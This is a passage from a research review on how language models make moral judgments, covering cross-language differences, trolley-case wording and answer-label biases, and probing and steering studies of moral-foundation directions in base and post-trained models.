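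The instruction to reason in Chinese also described the model as a native Chinese speaker, which may have prompted it to play a part, and its reasoning was only about a quarter as long in Chinese as in English. When Li and colleagues told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank by 12% to 33%, so role-playing probably explains some of it but not most. Some Chinese-made models also kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English. Among the models that complied, the ratio on the Chinese dilemmas was about 1.6 to 1.

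### Whether languages differ in the morality that models learn from them

If models learn moral views from text, and people write from experience, a model might learn different views from Danish than from Bengali. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, proposed a specific version of this idea. Where officials are corrupt and courts unreliable, people may come to see bribery or not paying taxes as a sensible way to cope, and their writing may reflect this. A model prompted in their language should then be more tolerant of such acts. Deceiving a friend has nothing to do with whether institutions work, so the model's tolerance of it should not vary by language in the same way.

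Powdthavee tested six chat models in nine languages, ranging from Danish, whose speakers mostly live under well-functioning institutions, to Bengali. In the first study, the models used a five-point scale to rate acts such as paying an official for a permit. Every preregistered test of the idea either failed or could not be run because the coding of the models' reasoning was too unreliable. Ratings varied no more between languages for institutional dilemmas than for personal ones. The language of the prompt explained less than 0.2% of the variation in ratings.

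The second study added dilemmas in which the state of the institutions mattered but the prompt did not mention it. Ratings of these dilemmas varied more between languages than ratings of the personal dilemmas did (p = 0.007). Powdthavee's explanation is that alignment training makes a model give the same answer in every language when the prompt contains a word such as "bribe", and that differences reappear when it doesn't.

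The main planned tests don't support this explanation well. Powdthavee predicted that ratings would vary more between languages when the stakes were implicit than when they were explicit. The difference was in the predicted direction but not significant (p = 0.086). Powdthavee also predicted that languages whose institutions differed more would differ more in their ratings, but the correlation was weak and not significant (0.16, p = 0.21). The correlation rose to 0.52 when Powdthavee excluded Chinese, a decision made after seeing the data.

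One planned comparison did succeed. The correlation with institutional differences was higher for implicit stakes than for explicit ones (p = 0.036), but largely because the correlation for explicit stakes was −0.28. A very similar set of explicit dilemmas gave +0.38 in the first study. Neither figure differed reliably from zero, and the change of sign suggests that both are mostly noise. The differences between languages were also small, with a standard deviation of about a third of a point even for the implicit dilemma on which they differed most.

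Farid and colleagues looked for a link between a community's values and a model's choices in a different way. UniMoral includes moral foundations scores for the people who judged its dilemmas. If models adapted to the community whose language they were using, those scores should help predict the models' choices, but they mostly did not. Care, which should matter everywhere according to moral foundations theory, did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages. Changing a prompt's language evidently affects models' judgments, but there is little sign that it makes them judge as speakers of that language do.

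### Tracing moral answers to training text

Models might give similar moral verdicts in different languages only because they repeat similar verdicts from their training text in each language. Farid and colleagues investigated this with OLMo-2-32B, whose training data is public, using OLMoTrace, which finds passages in a model's answers that also occur word for word in its training data. In 26,382 English answers, about 3% of the tokens were in such passages, and the share was similarly low in the other languages.

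The model's step-by-step reasoning contained 86% of the matching tokens, and its decisions contained only about 1%. Correct and incorrect answers contained the same amount of matching text, so copying did not help the model get answers right. The documents that matched most often in English included a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making in management, an online debate about utilitarianism and a pastor's blog.

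These results make wholesale copying unlikely, but the model could still have learned verdicts from particular stories and then expressed them in different words. The 3% also depends partly on the search settings, which capped the density of matching passages. Each decision in this experiment was a number such as 1 or 0, which could hardly match a distinctive passage of text.

Farid and colleagues also report that answers mostly matched documents in the same language, and infer that models reach similar moral conclusions from different evidence. But a search for identical wording will nearly always match a Russian sentence to a Russian document, even if the model learned the judgment from English, which made up most of its training text. Testing whether it did would require retraining the model with some of the text removed or altered.

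### Models without assistant training

Nearly all this evidence comes from post-trained models. The studies by Huang, Li, Powdthavee, Vida and their colleagues all used such models. Farid and colleagues gave their models detailed instructions about answer format, which suits assistants better than base models, and the tool they used to trace OLMo's answers also searched OLMo's post-training data. Jin and colleagues designed their prompts to get definite answers from safety-trained models. When they altered four open models to refuse less often, the models' choices moved closer to people's, so at least some of the earlier mismatch came from post-training.

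The one clear exception is an older paper, *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022). In it, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues studied encoders, a type of language model that learns by filling in missing words and converts text into lists of numbers. They put verbs into questions such as "Should I [verb]?" in Arabic, Czech, German, English and Chinese. They then found the direction along which an encoder's numbers for these questions varied most, and checked whether a verb's position along that direction matched people's ratings of the action.

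The method mostly failed with untuned encoders. For XLM-R, an encoder trained on many languages, the correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.30 in English to 0.10 in Chinese. Hämmerl and colleagues then tuned the encoders to recognise whether one sentence follows from another, which teaches them to represent whole sentences but not to tell right from wrong. After this tuning, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.86.

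They also tuned five encoders, each trained on text in a single language. The moral scores of any two encoders correlated at 0.86 to 0.92. This is the only result here that tests the bolder prediction, and it is favourable. English-dominated pretraining cannot explain why a Czech encoder agrees with a Chinese one, nor can assistant training, since the encoders had none.

Translation could still explain the agreement between the five encoders, because Hämmerl and colleagues tuned them on versions of the same English dataset and tested them on translated verbs. Before any tuning, the Chinese encoder already had a correlation of 0.70 with human ratings, which suggests that it had learned some of the moral ordering from Chinese text. The Arabic encoder had a correlation of 0.46, but the English, German and Czech ones were near zero or negative. The test is also easy, because judging whether to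 smile at someone or kill them requires only recognition. The encoders often misunderstood negation, so they could not have applied a rule about means, side effects or consent.

For larger and more capable models, these studies therefore cannot establish whether agreement between languages was already present in the base model or came from post-training. They also cannot show that post-training hides differences the base model had learned, as Powdthavee suggests, because Powdthavee did not test base models. Comparing each base model with its post-trained version, on the same stories in the same languages, would help settle both questions. Native speakers should write the stories, and some of the models should have been trained mainly on languages other than English. The stories should also include matched pairs that test for a rule, since models can agree about obvious wrongs without sharing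 a rule.

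## How models handle trolley cases and changes of wording

Judgments produced by a moral grammar should depend on the structure of a case, not its wording. Researchers have tested both predictions, usually in separate studies. Nearly all of these studies used chat models, so their results are better evidence about finished assistants than about what pretraining alone produces.

### Harm as a means or a side effect

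In MoCa, an early attempt published in 2023, Allen Nie and others collected stories from psychology experiments and compared models' answers with people's. Newer models agreed with people more often overall, but they gave different weights than people did to the factors the experiments varied. The collection was fairly small, and the models' training text could have included the papers the stories came from.

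In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write new stories. Each has eight versions, which vary whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it. In one story, an architect called Noor renovates a park, and residents can't use it for a while. In another version, the city would have closed the park anyway. In a third, Noor fails to stop a colleague from renovating it.

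People rated an act as less permissible when the harm was a means to an end (by 0.09 points) and when it was avoidable (by 0.24 points). GPT-4's and Claude 2's ratings shifted in the same direction in both cases. Neither the people nor the models judged causing harm to be worse than failing to prevent it. The effects on people's ratings were small, perhaps because the harms were mild and the stories left more details open than a trolley case does.

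These stories are a weaker test than they seem, because some contain the phrase "as a means to", and a model can respond to the phrase without working out what causes what. When GPT-4 wrote the stories, it confused means with side effects so often that Fränken and colleagues had to generate the two versions separately. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 couldn't tell means from side effects, but it makes the phrase a more likely explanation for its ratings.

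*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate dilemmas that independently vary whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the agent uses personal force, and whether the agent benefits. The study tested six models that accept both text and images. In text dilemmas, Llama 3.2 90B was less likely to choose the act when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect, with a coefficient of −0.42 in log odds. The effect for GPT-4o-mini was not significant.

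A coefficient of −0.42 multiplies the odds of acting by e^(−0.42), or about 0.66, so a model that was otherwise evenly split would act about 40% of the time. In the 42-country survey, the drop in people's approval between the ordinary side track and the loop corresponds to a coefficient of −0.51. Llama's sensitivity to means was therefore about as large as people's, though the dilemmas were different. Llama's answers also depended on the numbers, as the principle of double effect requires. Its probability of acting rose from about 0.1 when ten people would die for each one saved to 0.6 when ten would be saved for each death.

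Llama lost this sensitivity when Yang and colleagues presented the dilemmas as pictures containing the written description. The coefficient for harm as a means went from −0.42 to +0.06, and the probability of acting stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the numbers. The models could copy out the text in the pictures almost perfectly, so they had the relevant facts. A rule about means and ends should apply to the same events in either format.

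### The switch and the footbridge

Many other studies use trolley cases, which are certainly in the models' training text. Some prompts depend on this. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated an earlier study whose prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem" and included the question "Should I pull the lever?" He then tried describing the case in full, and asking whether the act was morally permissible instead of whether the user should do it. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

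| Model | Switch: original | Switch: described | Switch: "permissible" | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o said "yes" to that prompt only 14% of the time, but this is weak evidence of moral disapproval because 69% of its answers were refusals or had no clear verdict. Himmelreich concludes that the request for personal advice had triggered safety behaviour. The 14% figure was also unstable, since the same version of GPT-4o had said "yes" 30% of the time nine days earlier.

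With the better prompts, GPT-4o separated the switch and footbridge cases completely, with a gap of about 100 percentage points. The gap for people was 38 points in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), where about 65% of participants judged it appropriate to sacrifice one person in the switch case and 27% in the footbridge case. The other three models gave inconsistent answers to the footbridge case.

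A large gap between these two cases is weak evidence of a rule about means, since they also differ in personal force and a model could have learned the usual answers. Learned answers could also explain the result in *A moral Turing test*, which reports that two versions of GPT-3.5 distinguished "personal" from "impersonal" dilemmas as people do. The dilemmas came from Joshua Greene's 2001 study, one of the best-known papers in moral psychology.

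### Wording that affects people too

Some changes of wording make no difference under Mikhail's rules but matter to most people. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) used dilemmas such as one in which the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. They reworded each dilemma to spell out the good the act would do, to describe the victims' suffering vividly, or to replace the strangers with the agent's own family. In each version, the killing is still a means to the rescue.

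Most of the 22 chat models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the forbidden act. In a survey of 132 people, the shifts were 8 points for spelling out the benefits, 11 for vivid suffering and 12 for family. The models' shifts were similar in size, but most models responded most to the spelled-out benefits, which moved people least. Martin's objection that Mikhail's rules don't mention people's tendency to favour their relatives therefore applies to models too, and a model that followed those rules perfectly would judge less like a person.

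### Inaction and the word "no"

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) reported four studies testing how much models' moral advice depends on how a question is worded. Dolan (2025) summarised the studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

In the first study, four chat models and 285 Americans answered 22 questions. Nine of the questions set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, and the models gave more altruistic answers than the people did. The other 13 were moral dilemmas on topics such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. On these, the models were much more likely than the people to recommend doing nothing.

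People also have this omission bias, preferring harm from inaction to harm from action. But the models favoured inaction whether or not the action would break a moral rule. A model that was simply strict about rules would instead recommend acting when a rule required it.

The models also had a bias towards answering "no". A model might answer "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" In the second study, Cheung's team rewrote the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions and recruited 474 new participants. The models again showed both biases, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The third study found the same contrast with everyday problems from Reddit, such as whether to help a roommate.

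In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat model, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on people's responses in psychology experiments. Only the chat model had strong omission and yes–no biases. Maier told Dolan that efforts to make the model a well-behaved chatbot had "induced the biases documented in our paper". Centaur had also been fine-tuned, so its results suggest that the kind of fine-tuning caused the biases.

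This is good evidence that the biases did not come from pretraining, at least in this family of models, but much weaker evidence that the base model judged well. A model that answered at random would also have no omission bias or yes–no bias. To conclude that chatbot training distorted moral structure already present in the base model, we would also need to know that the base model's answers depended on what happened in each dilemma.

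### Separating the verdict from the answer

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a bias towards "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. A model may answer "no" because it rejects the proposal, favours the word itself, or favours whichever option comes second. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these causes by putting 20 published dilemmas to ten recent models about 1.35 million times.

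The basic calculation uses a pair of opposite questions. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses sacrificing one person for the greater good when "yes" expresses that view, and p₋ the probability that it does so when "no" expresses it. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋,

where z measures the model's stance and b the pull of the answer format. In an invented example, a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" 30% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 90% of the time. This gives z = 0.2, a slight leaning towards the sacrifice, and b = −0.6, a strong pull towards "no". A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model was against the sacrifice, and one who asked only the second would conclude the opposite.

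Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had an average b of −0.91, close to the maximum. Huang also reversed the printed order of "yes" and "no", and attributed −0.70 of b to the words and −0.21 to their position. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased on the opposite questions, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it favoured the affirmative verdict by +0.42, whatever that verdict was. The bias towards "no" is therefore not a fixed property of language models, and a model can pass the usual test of reversing the question and still have a large bias of another kind.

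The pull was strongest on dilemmas where a model had no clear leaning and almost vanished where it had one. Extended reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's figure closer to zero by 0.70, but it did not remove every kind of bias in every model.

### "Case 1" and "(A)"

A model's apparent moral preferences can depend on how the answers are labelled. In a 2024 study, Kazuhiro Takemoto asked models whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail, and reported that most of them, like people, favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced the results for the chat version of Llama 2 7B. When they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the model's preferences reversed.

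With the new labels, the model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no usable answer. These responses should have shown no preferences, so Oh and Demberg checked how Takemoto's program had arranged the dilemmas. It had labeled the option that saved more people "Case 1" three times as often as "Case 2", and had done the same with the option that saved pets. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to favor saving more people and saving pets.

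They balanced the dilemmas and retested several models with 16 versions of the prompt, which differed in details such as labels, order and punctuation. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in this part of the study, gave the same answer to all 16 in only 12.6% of dilemmas. This standard is strict, because a model with a 10% chance of changing its answer at each of the 15 rewordings would meet it only 21% of the time.

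A more informative test used dilemmas in which the two groups differed in only one respect. The next table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B gave inconsistent answers to three versions of a prompt. Random guessing would be inconsistent 75% of the time.

| Difference between the groups | Answers that varied |
|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% |
| More people or fewer | 22% |
| High or low social status | 45% |
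| Fit or unfit | 59% |
| Young or old | 59% |
| Men or women | 70% |

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason morally about dilemmas. Their figures for this model also allow a kinder interpretation. It had fairly stable preferences about species and numbers and almost none about sex, which many people would consider the right attitude. The prompt still required a choice between the sexes, so the labels determined the answer. Huang's finding that the answer format matters most when a model has no clear leaning fits this interpretation. The smaller models deserve less credit, because the chat version of Llama 2 7B gave varying answers in at least half of the dilemmas of every type.

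### The setting and the speaker

Details of the story can also influence a verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tested the effect of adding emotionally positive or negative material that had no bearing on the case. On items from the Norm Bank, the collection used to train Delphi, the average change in the probability of a verdict ranged from about 6% to 48%. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models handled superficial noise fairly well but were very sensitive to the point of view from which the story was told.

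Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, looked for an explanation inside the model. They gave 31 trolley prompts to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Every prompt set one life against five, and they varied either the switching mechanism or the identities of the people. The model recommended intervening in 19 cases, advised against it in one, and gave no definite answer in 11. With only one response to each prompt, some of this variation could be chance.

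Dasdan and colleagues also recorded which neurons, the network's individual units, were most active, using software that writes a short description of what each neuron responds to. About 5% of the recorded neurons had descriptions related to ethics. Some of the most active neurons had descriptions that matched the story's setting instead, such as its switching mechanism. The researchers suggest that a prompt's vocabulary selects a "frame" within which the model produces its moral answer. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because they did not change any activations to see whether the verdict changed. Any system would need to represent a lever to understand a story about one, whether or not the lever affected its judgment.

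A prompt can also change the moral outlook a model expresses by naming a speaker. In 2023, Gabriel Simmons asked several models, including GPT-3, to justify moral judgments as a liberal or a conservative. The models' vocabulary shifted towards the moral foundations associated with each group, which Simmons called "moral mimicry". In a base model, this shift is part of continuing text in a given voice, not an error.

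### Whether these are failures of performance

A defender of moral structure in models can reply that these failures concern performance rather than competence. The model might represent the right distinctions but fail to use them when answering "yes" or "B". Linguists make the same argument about a speaker who gets lost in a long sentence, and they can support it with evidence of a memory limit that does not depend on their theory of grammar. The speaker does better with a pencil and more time, and has similar trouble remembering long lists of digits.

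Some evidence of this kind supports the reply in the case of answer labels. Oh and Demberg included a control in which one option killed people and the other killed nobody. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 98% of the time with "(A)" first, but only 79% of the time with "(B)" first. The drop is unlikely to reflect a change in its moral judgment about killing. Unfamiliar label order seems to interfere with its answers even when the moral question is easy.

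Huang provides evidence that the yes–no bias can conceal a stable judgment that researchers can measure in other ways. Models rated how acceptable each course of action was, on scales that varied in length, direction and wording. They also stated their decisions in free text. Two other models classified these responses and agreed on 99.3% of them. The decisions matched the ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas.

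But a model could judge each of 20 published dilemmas consistently by remembering them or by matching them to familiar cases, without applying a rule. To show competence with a moral grammar, its format-free verdicts would also have to follow the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect in new stories whose wording did not reveal that difference.

Demont's worry that moral grammarians choose which judgments reveal competence also applies to prompts. Depending on the prompt, o3-mini's approval of pushing the man off the footbridge was 2%, 71% or 53%, so anyone who claims the model has a moral rule has to choose which prompt reveals competence before seeing the figures. If they chose free-text answers, and those answers still varied with irrelevant wording, they would have to accept that the model lacked the rule.

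The bias towards inaction is harder to attribute to wording alone, because the difference between acting and letting harm happen is part of the scenario, and many people think it matters morally. A chat model that favours inaction in every format may have acquired a moral view from its training, even if its developers never intended it. The comparison with base Llama suggests that this view was absent before chatbot training. We can't tell from it whether the base model had a better rule or no rule, because none of these studies tested a base model on matched cases of harm as a means and harm as a side effect.

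## Moral structure inside base models

A chat model's moral verdict can change when the answer labels change, and a base model may not give a verdict at all. Researchers can avoid both problems by studying activations, which a model computes for every text it processes, regardless of what it writes next. But activations also contain a lot of information that the model may never use, so moral patterns in them are hard to interpret even though they are easy to find.

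### How researchers read and change activations

A difference-of-means direction is one group of texts' average activations, A, minus another group's, B, usually scaled to a length of 1:

v = (A − B) / |A − B|,

where |A − B| is the length of the difference. Suppose each text had only two activations. If stories about cruelty average (5, 6) and stories about bad table manners average (2, 2), the difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v is (0.6, 0.8). A new story with activations h = (4, 5) gets a score v·h of 6.4. The cruelty average scores 7.8 and the manners average 2.8, so the new story looks more like cruelty.

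A linear probe also yields a direction, but training finds it by adjusting the probe's weights to separate the labelled examples as well as possible. A probe trained this way can overfit. Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on 64 sentences with 2,048 activations apiece. A probe with that many weights could perfectly separate 64 randomly labelled sentences, so only its accuracy on new sentences is informative. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a further check called a control task, in which the same kind of probe learns arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success with the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

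Unlike both of those methods, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need anyone to supply labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. The one Yu and colleagues used for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features and uses 64 of them for each token. Since most features are inactive on most texts, researchers can collect the texts that activate a feature strongly and try to work out what they have in common.

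None of these methods shows that a model uses the information they find. To test this, researchers steer the model by replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. In the two-number example, a story at (3, 1) has a cruelty score of 2.6. Adding 2v moves it to (4.2, 2.6) and raises the score to 4.6. Ablation instead subtracts the part of the activations that lies along v, which brings the score to zero. If either intervention changes the model's output in the predicted way, the later layers must respond to something along that direction.

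### From one moral direction to five

In 2022, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported a "moral direction" in an encoder. An action's position along that direction roughly matched people's judgments. Hämmerl and colleagues later applied the same method to five languages. A single direction can rank actions from worst to best, but it can't represent theft and treason as different kinds of wrong.

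Yu and colleagues looked for a separate direction for each of the five original moral foundations. They studied seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the post-trained version of each. For each foundation, they used just over 200 one-sentence vignettes to compute the direction that runs from breaches of social convention to violations of that foundation. They then used these directions to score Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. This is a hard test because the posts are ordinary online writing, unlike the vignettes, which are tidy descriptions of what "you see".

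In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, posts about the foundation scored higher on its direction than control posts did, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen post about the foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen control post, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every combination had an AUC above 0.55, but most were only slightly above it. The median AUC across base models was 0.61 for authority, the easiest foundation to separate from control posts, and 0.56 for loyalty, the hardest.

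The sizes of the gaps are more informative than the fact that all 35 were positive. For each combination, Yu and colleagues reported the layer with the largest gap in the expected direction, which makes it much easier for all 35 to come out positive. On average across the five foundations, the gap went the wrong way in a third of layers in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The base models seem to register each foundation in unfamiliar text, but only weakly along these particular directions.

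### What the features respond to

To see what these broad directions consist of, Yu and colleagues picked the sparse autoencoder features closest to each one. They searched 50,000 web documents for passages that strongly activated those features and had GPT-5.1 describe what the passages had in common. Five people who knew moral foundations theory checked the descriptions and corrected about 8% of them.

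In base Llama 3.1 8B, one feature near the care direction responded to text about early childhood development, and another to text about safety policy. Two features near the sanctity direction responded to text about the religious education of Christian children. In the chat version, separate care features responded to physical suffering and emotional distress. These are sensible components of care and sanctity, though no one trained the autoencoder to find them.

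Other features look more like topics or words than moral concerns. The chat model's authority features included one for mentions of assistants, whose sample passage was about an assistant professor. Another responded to confident expert advice, such as tips on clearing clutter. One of the chat model's fairness features responded to discussions of the strength of evidence in medical studies. A direction made from vignettes about disobedience evidently picks up much general vocabulary about rank and expertise. The search found no features that GPT-5.1 could confidently link to loyalty, a gap that Yu and colleagues attribute to the limited number of documents.

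### Base models and their post-trained versions

The base models already distinguish between the foundations, so post-training did not create these distinctions. It widened some gaps and narrowed others. Yu and colleagues found that the gap for care grew by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama 3.1 8B and the gap for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral 7B. In Qwen2.5 7B, the gaps for all five foundations shrank, by 0.09 to 0.34. In Llama 3.1 70B, no gap changed by more than 0.14. They conclude that post-training selectively rewires a structure that pretraining has already produced.

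The gains are more convincing than the losses. Yu and colleagues compared each pair of models at the layer where the base model had done best, which puts the post-trained model at a disadvantage. But the post-trained Qwen2.5 models usually did no better at their own best layers, so the disadvantage probably doesn't explain all of the decline.

Post-training also made the directions more consistent in the Llama models. The share of layers where the gap was reversed fell from 33% to 4% in the 8B model and from 25% to 3% in the 70B model. The distinctions were present before post-training, but they were reversed in enough layers that "rewiring" may understate the change.

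*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about different categories. It compared six moral systems, including deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, in 13 open models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The structure it describes was already recoverable in base models. Supervised fine-tuning reshaped that structure, but later preference training did not. If this is right, the example answers that developers write for supervised fine-tuning affect a model's moral representations more than the comparisons they collect for preference training.

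### Whether five labels guarantee five directions

Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six moral foundations in three base OLMo models and found that the six directions varied along five independent dimensions at every layer. Five is the maximum for six directions measured from their average, and six random directions reach it too. Even arbitrary groups of sentences will almost never produce identical directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The result rules out a model with only one moral direction, but it does not show that six is the right number.

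High accuracy doesn't show this either. All six moral probes reached 100% at their best layers, but each was tested on only 16 sentences, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. Probes for verb tense and sentence topic also reached 100%. If researchers labelled sentences by Curry's seven kinds of cooperation, they would presumably find seven directions.

The labels do not determine how the directions relate to each other, so this is where the data could support or contradict moral foundations theory. The theory predicts an individualizing group (care and fairness) and a binding group (loyalty, authority and sanctity). Yu and colleagues measured how well each pair of foundations could be told apart in the Reddit posts, and in most models they found a different arrangement:

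| Prediction from the theory | Result in 14 models |
|---|---|
| Fairness is closer to care than to authority | True of 2 models; fairness was closer to authority in the other 12 |
| Sanctity belongs with loyalty and authority | Sanctity stood apart from the other four foundations in 12 models |
| Loyalty and authority are close but distinct | They were close in every model, and in some almost indistinguishable |

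The gap between loyalty and authority was between 0.06 and 0.27 standard deviations. Yu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the usual two groups do not appear, and describe care and sanctity as fairly isolated, with the other three foundations bunched between them. This fits poorly with their main conclusion that models separate morality into "multiple, irreducible geometric dimensions", because the five directions produced from the five labels form something closer to three well-separated groups.

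One suggestion is that loyalty and authority are close together because training rewards compliance. But they were also close in the base models, so post-training cannot be the whole explanation. A simpler explanation is that people often write about the two together, for instance when describing a soldier who deserts or an employee who goes over the boss's head.

Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the individualizing and binding groups either, although the test was too weak to detect them. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even if the predicted division had fitted best, the probability of that happening by chance would have been one in ten, above the usual limit of one in twenty. In the smallest model, however, the predicted division never ranked higher than fourth at any layer. This is mild evidence against it, because it should have ranked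 first if the model were organised as the theory predicts.

Loyalty and authority are close in both studies, but the results for sanctity differ. In the smallest OLMo model, sanctity most often grouped with care, at 10 of 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protection, of people in the case of care and of sacred things in the case of sanctity. The difference could come from the models, the sentences or the contrast. One study compared violations with breaches of convention, and the other compared moral sentences with neutral ones.

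A further comparison suggests that the directions depend heavily on the sentences used to calculate them. Reblitz-Richardson recalculated the six directions from 30 published vignettes and compared them with the directions from the original sentences using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity between the two versions of each foundation's direction ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Among the directions from the vignettes, those for different foundations had an average similarity of 0.42 to 0.62, depending on the layer.

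Reblitz-Richardson reads the positive match between datasets as evidence that the directions belong to the model and not to one set of sentences. The match is some evidence for this, because unrelated directions would score close to zero. But the care direction from one dataset seems to be more similar to that dataset's directions for other foundations than to the care direction from another dataset. Part of this is noise, since each vignette direction is computed from five sentences, and the shared set of neutral sentences makes directions within a dataset more alike. Even so, it would be unwise to treat any one of these directions as the model's concept of care.

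Reblitz-Richardson also grouped the moral sentences by their activations, without using the foundation labels. The best score was 0.032, where 1 means the groups match the foundations perfectly and 0 means they match no better than chance. So the distinctions between foundations are present in the activations, but they aren't the main way moral sentences differ. Finding five or six directions with labels doesn't show that the model itself divides morality into five or six parts.

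### What the moral directions share

The clearest finding about organisation is that the moral directions partly align. In the smallest OLMo model, Reblitz-Richardson found an average cosine similarity of 0.26 between the directions for the six moral foundations, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic). Both measurements used the same method and sample sizes, so the method does not make every set of directions look alike.

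A different procedure could easily have inflated the similarity between the moral directions. When Reblitz-Richardson compared all the non-moral concepts with the same 40 neutral sentences, instead of giving each sentence its own matched partner, their average similarity rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure of 0.26. It rose because all six directions then contained the same difference between distinctive sentences and bland ones. The moral sentences had matched partners, so this shared difference cannot explain their similarity.

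Emotion might explain what the moral directions share. Cruelty, betrayal and oppression are all upsetting, so a direction from calm sentences to upsetting ones would be part of every foundation's direction. Only one of the six non-moral concepts was sentiment. A better control would use several kinds of emotional but morally neutral sentences, such as sentences about bereavement, illness and fear of heights, and test whether their directions share as much as the moral ones do. Reblitz-Richardson names a control of this kind but did not run it.

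Moral value can also affect judgments that have nothing to do with morality. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked models to rate how grammatical sentences were and how much objects were worth. Models rated well-formed sentences as less grammatical if they described moral wrongs, and objects as less valuable if someone had used them to cause harm. Moral value also influenced people's ratings somewhat, but it influenced the models' ratings too much. In an earlier version of the work, which covered only grammar, the problem appeared in some models but not others.

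Ablating the moral direction made both kinds of rating more like people's. This improvement suggests that the models represent grammaticality separately and that moral value interferes with it, because removing a single direction used for every kind of goodness should have damaged their grammar ratings. It also shows that a direction researchers call moral can influence judgments well outside morality.

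*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports a related pattern within morality, in which each of six moral systems had its own direction, but all the directions lay in a small shared subspace that the paper associates with endorsement. The directions could partly substitute for one another when researchers intervened on them, though not equally well. A model might therefore distinguish a utilitarian argument from a deontological one but use much the same mechanism to approve of either.

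This weakens Yu and colleagues' argument against harm-based theories such as the dyadic account. They infer several moral foundations from separate directions, but separate directions can still feed into one common evaluation. The shared subspace concerns endorsement, not harm, so it doesn't show that the dyadic account is right either.

### When moral structure appears in training

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, studied when moral distinctions become readable during pretraining. The study used 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, which are published copies of the model's weights saved between step 0 and step 36,000. One probe had to separate sentences that differed in a single morally loaded word. Another used sentences built from milder words, where the moral meaning was supposed to depend on how the words combined. Two more probes, for sentiment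 and grammar, provided a comparison.

The word-count baseline in the table is the accuracy of a simple classifier based only on which words a sentence contains, not on the model's activations.

| Difference between the paired sentences | Example | Word-count baseline | First checkpoint above 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | "betrayed" or "greeted" the woman | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
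| One positive or negative adjective | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning of combined words | Lying to parents to "protect" or "humiliate" a brother | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammatical word order | "handed the finished report" or "handed finished the report" | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

These accuracies are averages over all 16 layers. The 5,000-step figure for combined words is approximate, since it varied from 4,000 to 7,000 depending on how Reblitz-Richardson split the sentences between training and testing.

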